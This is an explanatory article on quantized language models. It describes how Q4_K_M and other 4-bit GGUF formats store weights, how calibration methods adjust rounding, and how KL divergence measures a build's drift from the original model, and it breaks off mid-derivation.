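# KL divergence as a measure of how far quantized language models drift from the original

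## Quantized language models and the question of fidelity

Quantization reduces the memory a language model needs by rounding its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that each takes up fewer bits. The smaller copy behaves slightly differently from the original, and the usual measure of that difference is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence). It compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next piece of a text and produces a single number, which is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Hobbyists use it to choose which quantized model to download, and researchers use it to rank compression methods. It does not directly measure changes a user would notice, such as a wrong answer where the original gave a right one, or help with a request that the original refused. How well it predicts such changes is partly an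 open question.

### From weights to words

Text goes into a language model as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The model is a long chain of arithmetic on those tokens, with the weights as its constants. At the end of the chain stands one number for every token in the vocabulary, its logit; the higher the logit, the likelier the token is to come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

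$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The program that runs the model then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the second token in the toy example would be chosen about 24% of the time. The program then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position.

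Rounding the weights changes the logits slightly. Suppose that in the toy example they become 1.9, 1.1 and 0, which gives probabilities of about 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09. Greedy decoding still picks the first token, but sampling picks the second slightly more often than before. If the two leading logits had been almost equal, the same change could have reversed their order. Because each chosen token becomes part of the input for every later one, one different choice can change the rest of the text.

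### Why people run quantized copies

The memory that the weights need follows from a one-line formula:

$$\text{bytes} = \frac{\text{number of weights} \times \text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

Eight billion weights at 16 bits each take 16 GB, which is more than many consumer graphics cards hold. At 4.9 bits each they take 4.9 GB. Running the model needs somewhat more memory, because the program also keeps intermediate results for the text so far. The 4.9-bit figure comes from the documentation of *quantize*, the compression tool in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally. It lists Meta's Llama-3.1-8B at 4.8944 bits per weight in Q4_K_M, a common "4-bit" format that averages more than four bits partly because it stores scaling factors along with the rounded weights. The 70-billion-weight version takes 43.1 GB and the 405-billion one 249.1 GB. Compared with the 16-bit weights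 that developers mostly publish, the format reduces size by a factor of a little over three. The documentation's comparison gives a factor of about six and a half because its "original" sizes assume 32 bits per weight.

Quantization can also make a model generate text faster. In llama.cpp's measurements, the Q4_K_M copy of Llama-3.1-8B generates about 72 tokens a second and the 16-bit version about 29. To produce each new token, the machine has to fetch essentially all the weights from memory, and fewer bytes take less time to fetch. When it reads a long prompt, the machine handles many tokens per fetch, so arithmetic tends to be the bottleneck, and the quantized copy is a little slower (822 tokens a second against 923).

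A developer typically releases a model's 16-bit weights with benchmark scores for them, and someone else makes the quantized versions. Each version, made by one method with one set of settings, is called a build. *PRISM* (2026), a study of how altered models drift from their originals, used published builds of seven models in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp. The builds of Qwen3-8B came from its developer, and those of the other six models came from three outside accounts, bartowski, mradermacher and QuantFactory. Making a build takes little skill, since a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face will do it without any setup. A build may also be made from a model that someone has already altered. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to systems at least two derivation steps away from an original, as when one person fine-tunes a model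 and another quantizes the result.

People often run a model file that no one has evaluated. Security researchers have begun to treat this as a supply-chain problem. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls it a verifiability gap, and *Broken on Arrival* (2026) deals with quantized files in public registries that do not work at all. One partial remedy is ggufpacker, a project cited in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, which checks whether a different machine can reproduce a build bit for bit from its recipe. This check establishes where a file came from but not how it behaves, and a build that writes fluently but departs from its original in one answer out of twenty is much harder to notice than one that produces garbage.

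### Two questions about a copy

One can judge a quantized build by how good it is or by how closely it imitates the reference model, meaning the unquantized original. People often confuse the two. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call accuracy and perplexity capability metrics because each scores a single model against an answer key or a text. They call KL divergence a distance metric because it compares two models with each other and needs no answer key. They also class flips as a distance metric, where a flip is a question whose answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression.

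Perplexity needs a proper definition, since it was the standard way to judge quantized models before KL divergence and still appears beside it. Take a text of $T$ tokens and look up, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

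A model that divided its probability equally among eight candidate tokens at every position, with the correct one always among them, would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so it is of little use for comparing models with different vocabularies. According to llama.cpp's documentation, its values are not directly comparable with those from other programs either. Comparing a quantized build with its original is at least valid when the same program measures both on the same text.

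It can still miss a great deal, for two reasons. The first is cancellation. Suppose the original gives probability 0.4 to each of two tokens that actually occur, and a copy gives 0.8 to one and 0.2 to the other. Both pairs multiply to 0.16, so both models have a perplexity of exactly 2.5, although the copy has doubled one probability and halved the other. Dutta and colleagues found signs that this happens on a large scale. They plotted the change in log-probability for each token of WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, under four quantization schemes, and the changes looked like noise spread symmetrically around zero. Noise of that kind averages out of the perplexity however large it is. (They are careful to call this a good analogy and not an established account of what compression does.)

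The other reason is that perplexity depends only on the probability given to the token that occurred. Suppose the next token is "cat" and both models give it a probability of 0.3. The original gives 0.5 to "dog" and 0.2 to "fox", and the copy swaps those two probabilities. Perplexity is identical, yet under greedy decoding the original writes "dog" and the copy writes "fox". In *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, the community benchmark localbench justifies reporting KL divergence on the grounds that models with similar perplexity can have very different token distributions.

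Accuracy can also hide drift, and it can even improve while the copy drifts. Dutta and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of Llama-2 13B chat made with the bitsandbytes library. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten, the copy scored 6.806 and the 16-bit original 6.515. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same copy changed its answer on 8.7% of the questions that the original had got right and on 16.9% of those it had got wrong. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains on MT-Bench to noise in GPT-4's grading. That is probably right, since the 70-billion-weight model's score fell from 7.431 to 7.018 under the same treatment. But grading noise cannot explain the changed answers on MMLU, so the copy is not a faithful substitute for the original, whatever its quality.

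If benchmark scores hold up, whether a quantized model's drift from the original matters depends on what the model is for. Dutta and colleagues argue that compression aims to produce a drop-in replacement, not a more capable model, which makes distance from the original the natural thing to measure. They also concede that accuracy may be enough when the intended task closely resembles the benchmark, and that flips are only a warning sign and may not lead to visible damage. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) lists uses that require agreement with the original: cached outputs, regression tests between model versions, and speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts only those it agrees with. Agreement also matters for safety testing, because a test of the 16-bit model's willingness to help with dangerous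 requests is evidence about a 4-bit build only to the extent that the two behave alike.

A measure of distance from the original model does not distinguish corrected mistakes from new ones, so a low value is reassuring only if the original was worth imitating, and a high value does not by itself mean that the copy is worse. Felicio also separates three steps that an accuracy score combines: compression shifts the next-token distribution, the shift changes some token choices, and those choices sometimes change the answer. KL divergence measures the first step, so any conclusion about the final answers is an inference.

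### How comparing whole distributions became common

Researchers were scoring compressed models by their agreement with the original before the current chat models existed. In 2021, Xu and colleagues proposed "label loyalty" and "probability loyalty" for compressed versions of BERT, an earlier language model. People running models on their own machines, though, relied almost entirely on perplexity until the winter of 2023–24, when some of them began writing code to compare full output distributions.

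One such script survives from 2 January 2024, written by a programmer who publishes as Ttl (2024). It runs the 16-bit model over a text and saves every logit, then runs the quantized model over the same tokens, applies softmax to both sets and reports the KL divergence, along with how often the two models rank the same token first. Soon afterwards, Kawrakow's *KL-divergence*, a change to llama.cpp's code, added the same two-pass comparison to the program itself, so anyone who could already measure perplexity could use it. Ttl's script weights the comparison by the quantized model's probabilities, while Kawrakow's version weights it by the original's, as Felicio does.

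Academic work reached the same conclusion that year. *Divergent Token Metrics* (2024) proposed judging compressed models by where their tokens diverge from the original's. The conference version of *Accuracy is Not All You Need* described accuracy and perplexity as "necessary but not sufficient" and recommended also measuring KL divergence and flips. The practice is now routine. llama.cpp's documentation lists perplexity and KL divergence as the usual measures of quantization loss, and the how-to guide *measuring model quantisation quality with kl divergence* (2026) presents KL divergence as the answer to "how well does the quant imitate the reference".

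Kawrakow, who added the KL divergence comparison to llama.cpp, has since written that he finds it a hassle to store the original's probabilities in a huge file to learn "essentially nothing new". He grants that KL divergence gives a much less uncertain average than perplexity for the same amount of text, which would have helped him in the early days, when a perplexity run on a 7-billion-weight model took 70 minutes. But he argues that the two measure the same thing. The logarithm of the ratio of the copy's perplexity to the original's is the average drop in log-probability, from original to copy, over the tokens that occurred in the text. KL divergence averages the same drop over all possible tokens, weighted by the original's probabilities. If tokens occur exactly as often as the original predicts, the two averages agree in the long run. For one set of builds, he found a correlation of 0.988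 between mean KL divergence and the logarithm of perplexity.

Human writing does not follow any model's predictions exactly, so a quantized copy can have a lower perplexity than the original on a given text. The logarithm of the ratio of the copy's perplexity to the original's is then negative, so it cannot equal the KL divergence, which is never negative.

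## How Q4_K_M and other 4-bit formats store a model's weights

### Rounding one block of weights

A 4-bit code has 16 possible values, 0 to 15. To store weights this way, the quantizer (the program that makes the compressed copy) divides them into small blocks and lays a grid of 16 evenly spaced values over each block. Two numbers fix the grid: an offset $m$, which is its lowest value, and a scale $d$, which is the step from one value to the next. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, runs the grid from the smallest weight in the block to the largest:

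$$m = w_{\min}, \qquad d = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{15}$$

It then replaces each weight $w$ with the code $q$ of the nearest grid value. The program that runs the model later turns the code back into an approximate weight $\hat w$:

$$q = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w - m}{d}\right), \qquad \hat w = d\,q + m$$

Take an invented block of eight weights that runs from −0.60 to 0.90. The offset is −0.60 and the scale is 1.5/15 = 0.1.

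| Original weight | Code | Reconstructed weight | Error |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| −0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| −0.37 | 2 | −0.40 | −0.03 |
| −0.12 | 5 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.04 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| 0.18 | 8 | 0.20 | +0.02 |
| 0.33 | 9 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| 0.56 | 12 | 0.60 | +0.04 |
| 0.90 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

No error can exceed half a step, which is 0.05 here. The squared errors add up to 0.0058.

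A single large weight makes the grid coarser for every weight in its block. If the last weight were 2.4 instead of 0.9, the range would be 3.0 and the step 0.2, so the other seven weights would typically have errors twice as large. Small blocks limit the number of weights affected, but every block must store its own scale and offset. At 16 bits each, these would add 32 bits to the 32 bits of codes in this example, for a total of 8 bits per weight. In a block of 32 weights, they add only one bit per weight, for a total of 5. Q4_1, an older llama.cpp format, uses blocks of 32 with a 16-bit scale and offset, and the reconstruction formula above.

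### The layout of Q4_K

Q4_K halves that overhead by quantizing the scales and offsets as well. It belongs to the "K-quants", a family of formats that arrived with llama.cpp's *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations*, a change to the program's code. Q4_K handles weights in groups of 256, called super-blocks, and divides each super-block into eight blocks of 32. Every block has its own scale and its own minimum, both stored as 6-bit integers between 0 and 63. Two 16-bit factors, shared by the whole super-block, convert those integers into real scales and offsets. The reconstruction formula for a weight in block $b$ is

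$$\hat w = (d \cdot s_b)\,q - (d_{\min} \cdot m_b)$$

where $q$ is the 4-bit code, $s_b$ and $m_b$ are the block's 6-bit integers, and $d$ and $d_{\min}$ are the shared factors. The second term is the distance below zero at which the block's grid begins. The documentation of C-Kernel-Engine, a separate project that implements the same formats, warns that adding this term instead of subtracting it is a common bug.

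The invented block above needs a scale of 0.1, which the integer 50 gives exactly if the shared factor $d$ is 0.002. With the same $d$, the quantizer would have to round an ideal scale of 0.101 to 0.100 or 0.102. The scales in Q4_K therefore have small rounding errors, in addition to those in the codes.

Modular's *block_Q4_K*, a reference page for the programming language Mojo, lists the fields of a super-block, and their sizes give the bit count directly.

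| Contents | Bytes |
| :--- | ---: |
| Shared factor for the scales, 16 bits | 2 |
| Shared factor for the minimums, 16 bits | 2 |
| Eight scales and eight minimums, 6 bits each | 12 |
| 256 codes, 4 bits each | 128 |
| Total | 144 |

$$\frac{144 \times 8 \text{ bits}}{256 \text{ weights}} = 4.5 \text{ bits per weight}$$

Published descriptions disagree about the width of the block scales. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, give it as 8 bits. Sixteen 8-bit numbers would need 16 bytes, which would bring the super-block to 148 bytes and the format to 4.625 bits per weight. An older header file in llama.cpp reserves 12 bytes for them and puts the format at 4.5 bits, and oxibonsai-core, an independent implementation, also has 6-bit scales in a 144-byte super-block. Six bits is the right figure. (The llama.cpp header contains a slip of its own: a comment describes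 "16 blocks of 32", which would make 512 weights.)

### What the M adds

Q4_K describes how to store one tensor, one of the large tables of numbers that hold a model's weights. Q4_K_M is a recipe for a whole file, and it keeps some tensors at higher precision. Qwen's *llama.cpp*, a guide to using the program with Alibaba's Qwen models, explains that a good mixture of types gives a much lower quantization error for slightly more bits per weight.

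Most language models are a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Under Q4_K_M, llama.cpp stores most tensors in Q4_K but puts these in Q6_K, a 6-bit relative that takes 6.5625 bits per weight:

- the output tensor, which turns the model's final internal state into logits;
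- in half the layers, the attention value tensor (`attn_v`), which determines what information attention passes along;
- in the same layers, the last tensor of the feed-forward part (`ffn_down`).

The rule for choosing the layers is to take the first eighth, the last eighth, and every third layer in between, which gives 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 layers in a 32-layer model. It appears in *llama-quant.cpp*, part of the copy of the llama.cpp code that ships with whisper.cpp, a related speech-recognition program.

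From this rule one can reproduce the bit count of a real file. In Llama-3.1-8B, the tensors that go to Q6_K hold about 1.53 billion of the 8.03 billion weights, or 19.1%. The average is then

$$4.5 + 0.191 \times (6.5625 - 4.5) \approx 4.89$$

which agrees with llama.cpp's documented 4.8944. The average depends on the model's proportions. For Llama 2 7B, whose smaller vocabulary makes for a smaller output tensor, llama.cpp lists 4.84. *GGUF quantization guide*, an online overview of the formats, gives about 4.5 bits for Q4_K_M, which is correct for the Q4_K type but too low for the file.

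The recipe has hand-written exceptions. In Llama-type models with 70 billion weights, eight attention heads share each set of value weights, so `attn_v` is an eighth the size of `attn_q`. The code therefore raises `attn_v` to at least a 5-bit type, which barely increases the file size. In models with eight "experts" (alternative feed-forward parts, of which only a few run for each token), the code raises `attn_v` to 8 bits, and a programmer left a note beside this rule to explore better strategies.

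The recipe also changes between versions of the program. llama.cpp's *Quantization imrovements for k_quants* moved the value and feed-forward tensors of the first two layers to Q6_K in the smaller mix, Q4_K_S. A LLaMA-2 file in that format grew from 3.563 to 3.592 GB, and its perplexity fell from 6.0041 to 5.9138. For Q4_K_S, the code in whisper.cpp instead uses Q5_K in the first four of 32 layers. When a model combines three attention tensors into one, whisper.cpp stores the combined tensor in Q5_K throughout a Q4_K_M file, whereas llama.cpp's *llama-quant.cpp*, which appears to be a later version, uses Q6_K in the selected layers and Q4_K in the rest.

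Users can override the default mixture of tensor types. The quantization tool in llama.cpp has a `--pure` option that turns the mixture off and another option that sets the type of any tensor by name. The label Q4_K_M on a download is therefore a good guide to its size, but it does not determine the precision of every tensor.

### Other 4-bit formats

Several alternatives to Q4_K are nearly the same size. Those below all give each block of 32 weights its own scale, but they differ in how precisely they store that scale, whether they also store an offset, and how they space the 16 values of the grid.

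| Format | Scale for each 32 weights | Offset | Grid | Bits per weight |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | ---: |
| Q4_0 | 16-bit | none | even steps | 4.5 |
| Q4_K | 6-bit, times a shared 16-bit factor | 6-bit, times a shared 16-bit factor | even steps | 4.5 |
| IQ4_XS | 6-bit, times a shared 16-bit factor | none | uneven steps from a fixed table | 4.25 |
| MXFP4 | 8-bit power of two | none | 4-bit floating-point values | 4.25 |

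Q4_K_S is missing from the table because it uses the same Q4_K type as Q4_K_M, with fewer tensors at higher precision. It keeps the output tensor in Q6_K but raises `attn_v` and `ffn_down` only in the earliest layers, and only to Q5_K. A Llama-3.1-8B file in Q4_K_S averages 4.6672 bits per weight.

Q4_0 is the simplest of the formats. In ggml, llama.cpp's underlying library, a Q4_0 block holds one 16-bit scale and 16 bytes of codes, so 32 weights take 18 bytes. Each weight is reconstructed by multiplying the scale by $q - 8$, where $q$ is the weight's 4-bit code, so values range from −8 to 7 times the scale. Both Q4_0 and Q4_K add half a bit per weight to the codes. Q4_0 uses it for one precise scale, while Q4_K divides it between a coarser scale and an offset. Qamar and colleagues call Q4_0 uniform because it applies one type to every tensor, but by default llama.cpp stores the output tensor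 of most models as Q6_K.

The old Q4_0 format is a natural choice when a developer has already trained a model to work with 4-bit weights. *Kimi K2.6 GGUF*, a page of builds of a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, includes one that stores the experts in a modified Q4_0 and everything else at 8 bits. The file averages 4.549 bits per weight and takes up 543.6 GiB. Its maker calls it "full size" because it was meant to match the 4-bit integers in Moonshot's official release.

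IQ4_XS saves a quarter of a bit per weight by dropping the minimums. Each super-block of 256 weights takes 1,088 bits: 1,024 for the codes, 48 for eight 6-bit scales and 16 for the shared factor. To make up for the missing minimums, the format looks up each code in a fixed table whose values lie closer together near zero, where most weights are. llama.cpp's *IQ4_XS*, the change that introduced the format, records an attempt to shrink it further by moving two attention tensors to a 3-bit type. Perplexity was good for the size, but text generation on an Apple M2 Max slowed from 28.8 to 21.7 tokens a second, and the developer moved the tensors back.

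MXFP4 uses floating-point codes. Each 4-bit code stores a sign and one of eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6). Each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit exponent that scales it by a power of two, so a block takes 17 bytes. Because the available scales are a factor of two apart, the grid usually fits the block's largest weight less closely than a Q4_0 grid does. llama.cpp's MXFP4 recipe uses the format only for the experts of a mixture-of-experts model and stores the other large tensors at 8 bits.

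### Symmetric and asymmetric grids

A grid without an offset, as in Q4_0, is called symmetric because it is centred on zero, while an asymmetric grid has an offset that lets it begin and end wherever the weights do. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) derives how much extra error a symmetric grid causes.

Suppose the weights lie between $L$ and $U$. Let $R = U - L$ be their range and $M = \max(|L|, |U|)$ the largest absolute value among them. An asymmetric grid of $n$ values has to cover only the range $R$. A symmetric one has to run from $-M$ to $M$, so its steps are longer:

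$$\Delta_{\text{asym}} = \frac{R}{n-1}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{sym}} = \frac{2M}{n-1}, \qquad \frac{\Delta_{\text{sym}}}{\Delta_{\text{asym}}} = \frac{2M}{R} = \gamma$$

The ratio $\gamma$ does not depend on the number of grid values. If the steps are small compared with the spread of the weights, rounding errors are about equally likely to fall anywhere between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$. Their variance is then

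$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} e^2\,de = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}$$

Since the variance grows with the square of the step,

$$\sigma^2_{\text{sym}} = \gamma^2\,\sigma^2_{\text{asym}}$$

A layer multiplies its weights by its inputs, which are the same under both grids, so the expected squared error in its output also grows by a factor of $\gamma^2$.

Helcig and colleagues consider weights in [−0.8, 1.2]. Here $R = 2.0$ and $M = 1.2$, so $\gamma = 2.4/2.0 = 1.2$, and the symmetric grid produces $1.2^2 = 1.44$ times the error variance. They describe 20% of the grid's capacity as wasted on the empty stretch from −1.2 to −0.8, but that stretch is a sixth of the grid. The 20% is how much longer the grid is than it needs to be.

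The eight weights in the first table also have a $\gamma$ of 1.2, since $M$ is 0.9 and $R$ is 1.5. A symmetric grid for them has steps of 0.12, and the squared errors add up to 0.0114 instead of 0.0058. The total nearly doubles, well above the predicted 44% increase, but the law describes an average over many weights, and eight are too few to test it.

The comparison holds the number of codes fixed and leaves out the bits needed to store the offset. One more bit per code roughly halves the step, so a variance factor of $\gamma^2$ is worth about $\log_2 \gamma$ bits per weight, or 0.26 bits for $\gamma = 1.2$. The minimums in Q4_K take up 0.25 bits per weight (6 bits for every 32 weights plus 16 for every 256), so at this degree of asymmetry the gain barely exceeds the added storage. Q4_1 stores a 16-bit offset for every 32 weights, which adds half a bit per weight, and $\gamma$ would have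 to exceed 1.41 to justify it.

In practice the advantage of asymmetric grids can be much larger. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Helcig and colleagues needed 5.5 bits per weight with asymmetric grids and 7.0 with symmetric ones to reach a 99% overlap between the next-token distributions of the original and the copy. If the variance law alone explained this 1.5-bit gap, $\gamma$ would be about 2.8. Either many groups of weights lie much further off centre than the example, or the variance within a single layer is only part of the explanation. Helcig and colleagues also found that the harm compounds from layer to layer and that a few early layers are especially sensitive.

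### How calibration changes the rounding

Round-to-nearest treats every weight in a block as equally important, but some weights multiply much larger inputs than others, so errors in those weights change the output more. Calibration methods run sample text through the original model, record the inputs that reach each weight, and use them to decide how to round.

llama.cpp's method is the importance matrix, or imatrix. Its logic follows from the output of a single row of weights, $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$. If rounding changes weight $i$ by $e_i$, the output changes by $\sum_i e_i x_i$. When the products of different errors average out, the expected squared change is

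$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_i e_i x_i\Big)^2\right] \approx \sum_i e_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_i^2]$$

The quantizer should minimize the sum of the squared errors in the weights, with each squared error multiplied by the average square of that weight's input. This doesn't require changing the file format, because the quantizer can choose any scale and offset for a block.

In the invented block, suppose that the weight 0.56 receives inputs five times as large as the others, so its squared error counts 25 times. With the scale of 0.1, the weighted error is 0.044, most of it from that one weight. A slightly smaller scale of 0.0967 puts a grid value exactly on 0.56 and reduces the weighted error to 0.0066, but it increases the total error on the other weights. The largest, 0.90, now lies beyond the end of the grid and becomes 0.85, and the unweighted sum of squared errors for the block rises from 0.0058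 to 0.0066.

GPTQ, which Frantar and colleagues published in 2023, also accounts for the products that the importance matrix ignores. It rounds a layer's weights a few at a time, and after each step it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error so far. Suppose two weights, 0.33 and 0.24, always receive the same input and must be rounded to multiples of 0.1. Round-to-nearest turns them into 0.3 and 0.2, so their sum falls from 0.57 to 0.50. GPTQ rounds 0.33 to 0.3, adds the missing 0.03 to the other weight to make 0.27, and rounds that to 0.3. The sum is now 0.60, so the error in the output is 0.03 instead of 0.07, even though the second weight is further from its original value than under round-to-nearest.

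According to Qwen's documentation, AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) uses a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on sample text, to find the important, or "salient", weights, then scales them so that quantization distorts them less. Doubling a weight and halving its input leaves their product unchanged, but the halved input also halves the effect of any rounding error in the weight. With steps of 0.1, the weight 0.33 would normally round to 0.3, an error of 0.03. Doubled to 0.66, it rounds to 0.7, which is equivalent to an original weight of 0.35, an error of 0.02. The worst possible error falls from 0.05 to 0.025. This works only if the enlarged weight does not widen the rounding steps for the rest of its block. Because AWQ changes the weights before rounding, it also works with other storage formats, and Qwen's documentation shows how to apply it before making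 a GGUF file.

All three methods depend on the sample text. Calibrating on English prose records different inputs than calibrating on program code, and may lead to different rounding of the same weights. In llama.cpp, an importance matrix is highly recommended but not required. Using one for Q4_K_M changes the errors but not the choice of tensor types, so the number of bits per weight stays the same. For some other formats, the matrix also affects the mix of tensor types. Without one, llama.cpp stores the `ffn_down` tensors of the first few layers of an IQ4_XS file in Q5_K instead of IQ4_XS as a precaution, which raises Llama-3.1-8B from about 4.42 to about 4.46 bits per weight.

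A format's layout also matters at a fixed size. Kawrakow (ikawrakow on GitHub) designed a type that uses exactly as many bits as Q4_K but allocates them differently. It has blocks of 16 weights instead of 32, no minimums, an uneven grid like that of IQ4_XS, and one extra bit per block that can shift the grid. For 256 weights, the codes take 1,024 bits, the sixteen 6-bit scales 96, the shared factor 16 and the shift bits 16, for a total of 1,152. On Llama-3.1-8B, he measured a perplexity 1.77% above the 16-bit model's, compared with 2.9% for Q4_K_S.

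## What KL divergence between two models measures

### One position, then many

Call the reference model's next-token distribution after a given text $p$ and the quantized build's $q$. For each token $i$, the log ratio $\log(p_i/q_i)$ is positive if the build makes the token less likely than the original does, and negative if it makes the token more likely. KL divergence is the average of these log ratios, with the original's probabilities as weights:

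$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose only three tokens are possible. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the quantized model gives them 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08.

| Token | $p_i$ | $q_i$ | $p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$ | $p_i\log(p_i/q_i) - p_i + q_i$ |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| First | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.1068 | 0.0068 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.22 | −0.0574 | 0.0126 |
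| Third | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.0235 | 0.0065 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0259 | 0.0259 |

The terms of the definition have mixed signs because the build takes probability from the first token and gives it to the other two. The last column adds $q_i - p_i$ to each term. These additions sum to zero, so the total stays the same. No term is now negative, because each equals $p_i(x - 1 - \log x)$ with $x = q_i/p_i$, and $x - 1 - \log x$ is never below zero. This proves that KL divergence cannot be negative and that it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The last column also shows more fairly where the divergence comes from. About half comes from the second token and a quarter from the third, which the original would choose only one time in twenty.

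A program that adds up the mixed-sign terms can still return a negative number. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, trace this to rounding. When two distributions nearly agree, the terms are much larger than their sum, so small errors in the terms can cause a large relative error in the sum. In their 16-bit tests on simple distributions, more than 85% of the computed values were off by at least 1% when the true divergence was near 0.001. Their fix for logits is to add up the non-negative terms instead.

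KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, as here, and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. In the example, 0.0259 nats means that when the original picks the next token at random from its own distribution, the build gives that token about 2.6% less probability than the original does, on geometric average. Good builds have small values, so some papers use thousandths of a nat. In the notation of *SHq* (2026), a paper on quantization grids, the example would be 26 mn.

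The order of the two models matters. Swapping them in the example changes the divergence only slightly, from 0.0259 to 0.0284, but the difference can be large. Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the build gives them 0.9999 and 0.0001, making the second token a hundred times rarer. Then $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.036 and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.0095. If the build had instead raised the second token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the two values would be swapped. With the original's probabilities as weights, losing an option therefore adds more divergence than gaining one. Felicio chooses $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ because the question is how compression disturbs the original's decisions. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same direction to compare published GGUF builds.

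For a text of $T$ tokens, mean KL is the average over positions:

$$\text{mean KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$$

At each position, both models receive the same preceding tokens, regardless of what either would have generated. The average over positions does not show how the divergence is distributed among them. A mean of 0.026 nats could come from a quantized model that differs slightly from the original at every position, or from one that matches it at 99 positions out of 100 and diverges by 2.6 nats at the other.

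KL divergence also does not measure whether the most probable token changes. In the three-token example, it stays the same. But if the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the quantized model gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the two models produce different tokens under greedy decoding. The divergence is only 0.0008 nats, a thirtieth of the value in the three-token example.

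### How logit errors turn into divergence

Rounding the weights changes the logits, so it helps to write the divergence in terms of them. Let $\delta_i$ be the build's logit for token $i$ minus the original's. Softmax then gives

$$q_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{\delta_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\delta_j}}$$

The denominator is the average of $e^{\delta}$ under $p$, or $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\delta}]$ for short. Taking logarithms gives $\log(p_i/q_i) = \log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\delta}] - \delta_i$, and averaging this under $p$ gives

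$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{\delta}\right] - \mathbb{E}_p[\delta]$$

If every logit moves by the same amount $c$, both terms equal $c$ and the divergence is zero. For example, logits of 7, 6 and 5 produce exactly the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0, even though the sum of squared logit errors between them is large.

When the changes are small, expanding the formula gives

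$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\,(\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average of $\delta$ under $p$. In the three-token example, half the variance is 0.0233, a tenth below the exact 0.0259. The next term of the expansion, a sixth of the third central moment, supplies nearly all of the missing 0.0026.

Each squared deviation counts in proportion to the token's probability. Raising the logit of a token with probability 0.5 by 1 produces a divergence of about 0.12 nats, while the same change to a token with probability 0.0001 produces less than 0.0001. Most of a vocabulary is extremely unlikely at any given position, so errors in most of the logits hardly matter. Errors also matter less where the original is confident. If rounding added independent random errors of variance $\sigma^2$ to all the logits, the expected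 divergence would be about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\Big(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\Big)$$

The term in brackets is 0.5 when two tokens are equally likely and about 0.02 when one has a probability of 0.99, so the same errors produce about 25 times as much divergence in the first case. Mean KL will therefore tend to be low on texts where the model is mostly certain, even if the errors are no smaller.

Because the formula is quadratic, doubling all the logit errors roughly quadruples the divergence. The same holds for the weights, as long as the logits respond to them in proportion. If $e$ is the list of rounding errors in the weights, then

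$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{\mathsf T} F\, e$$

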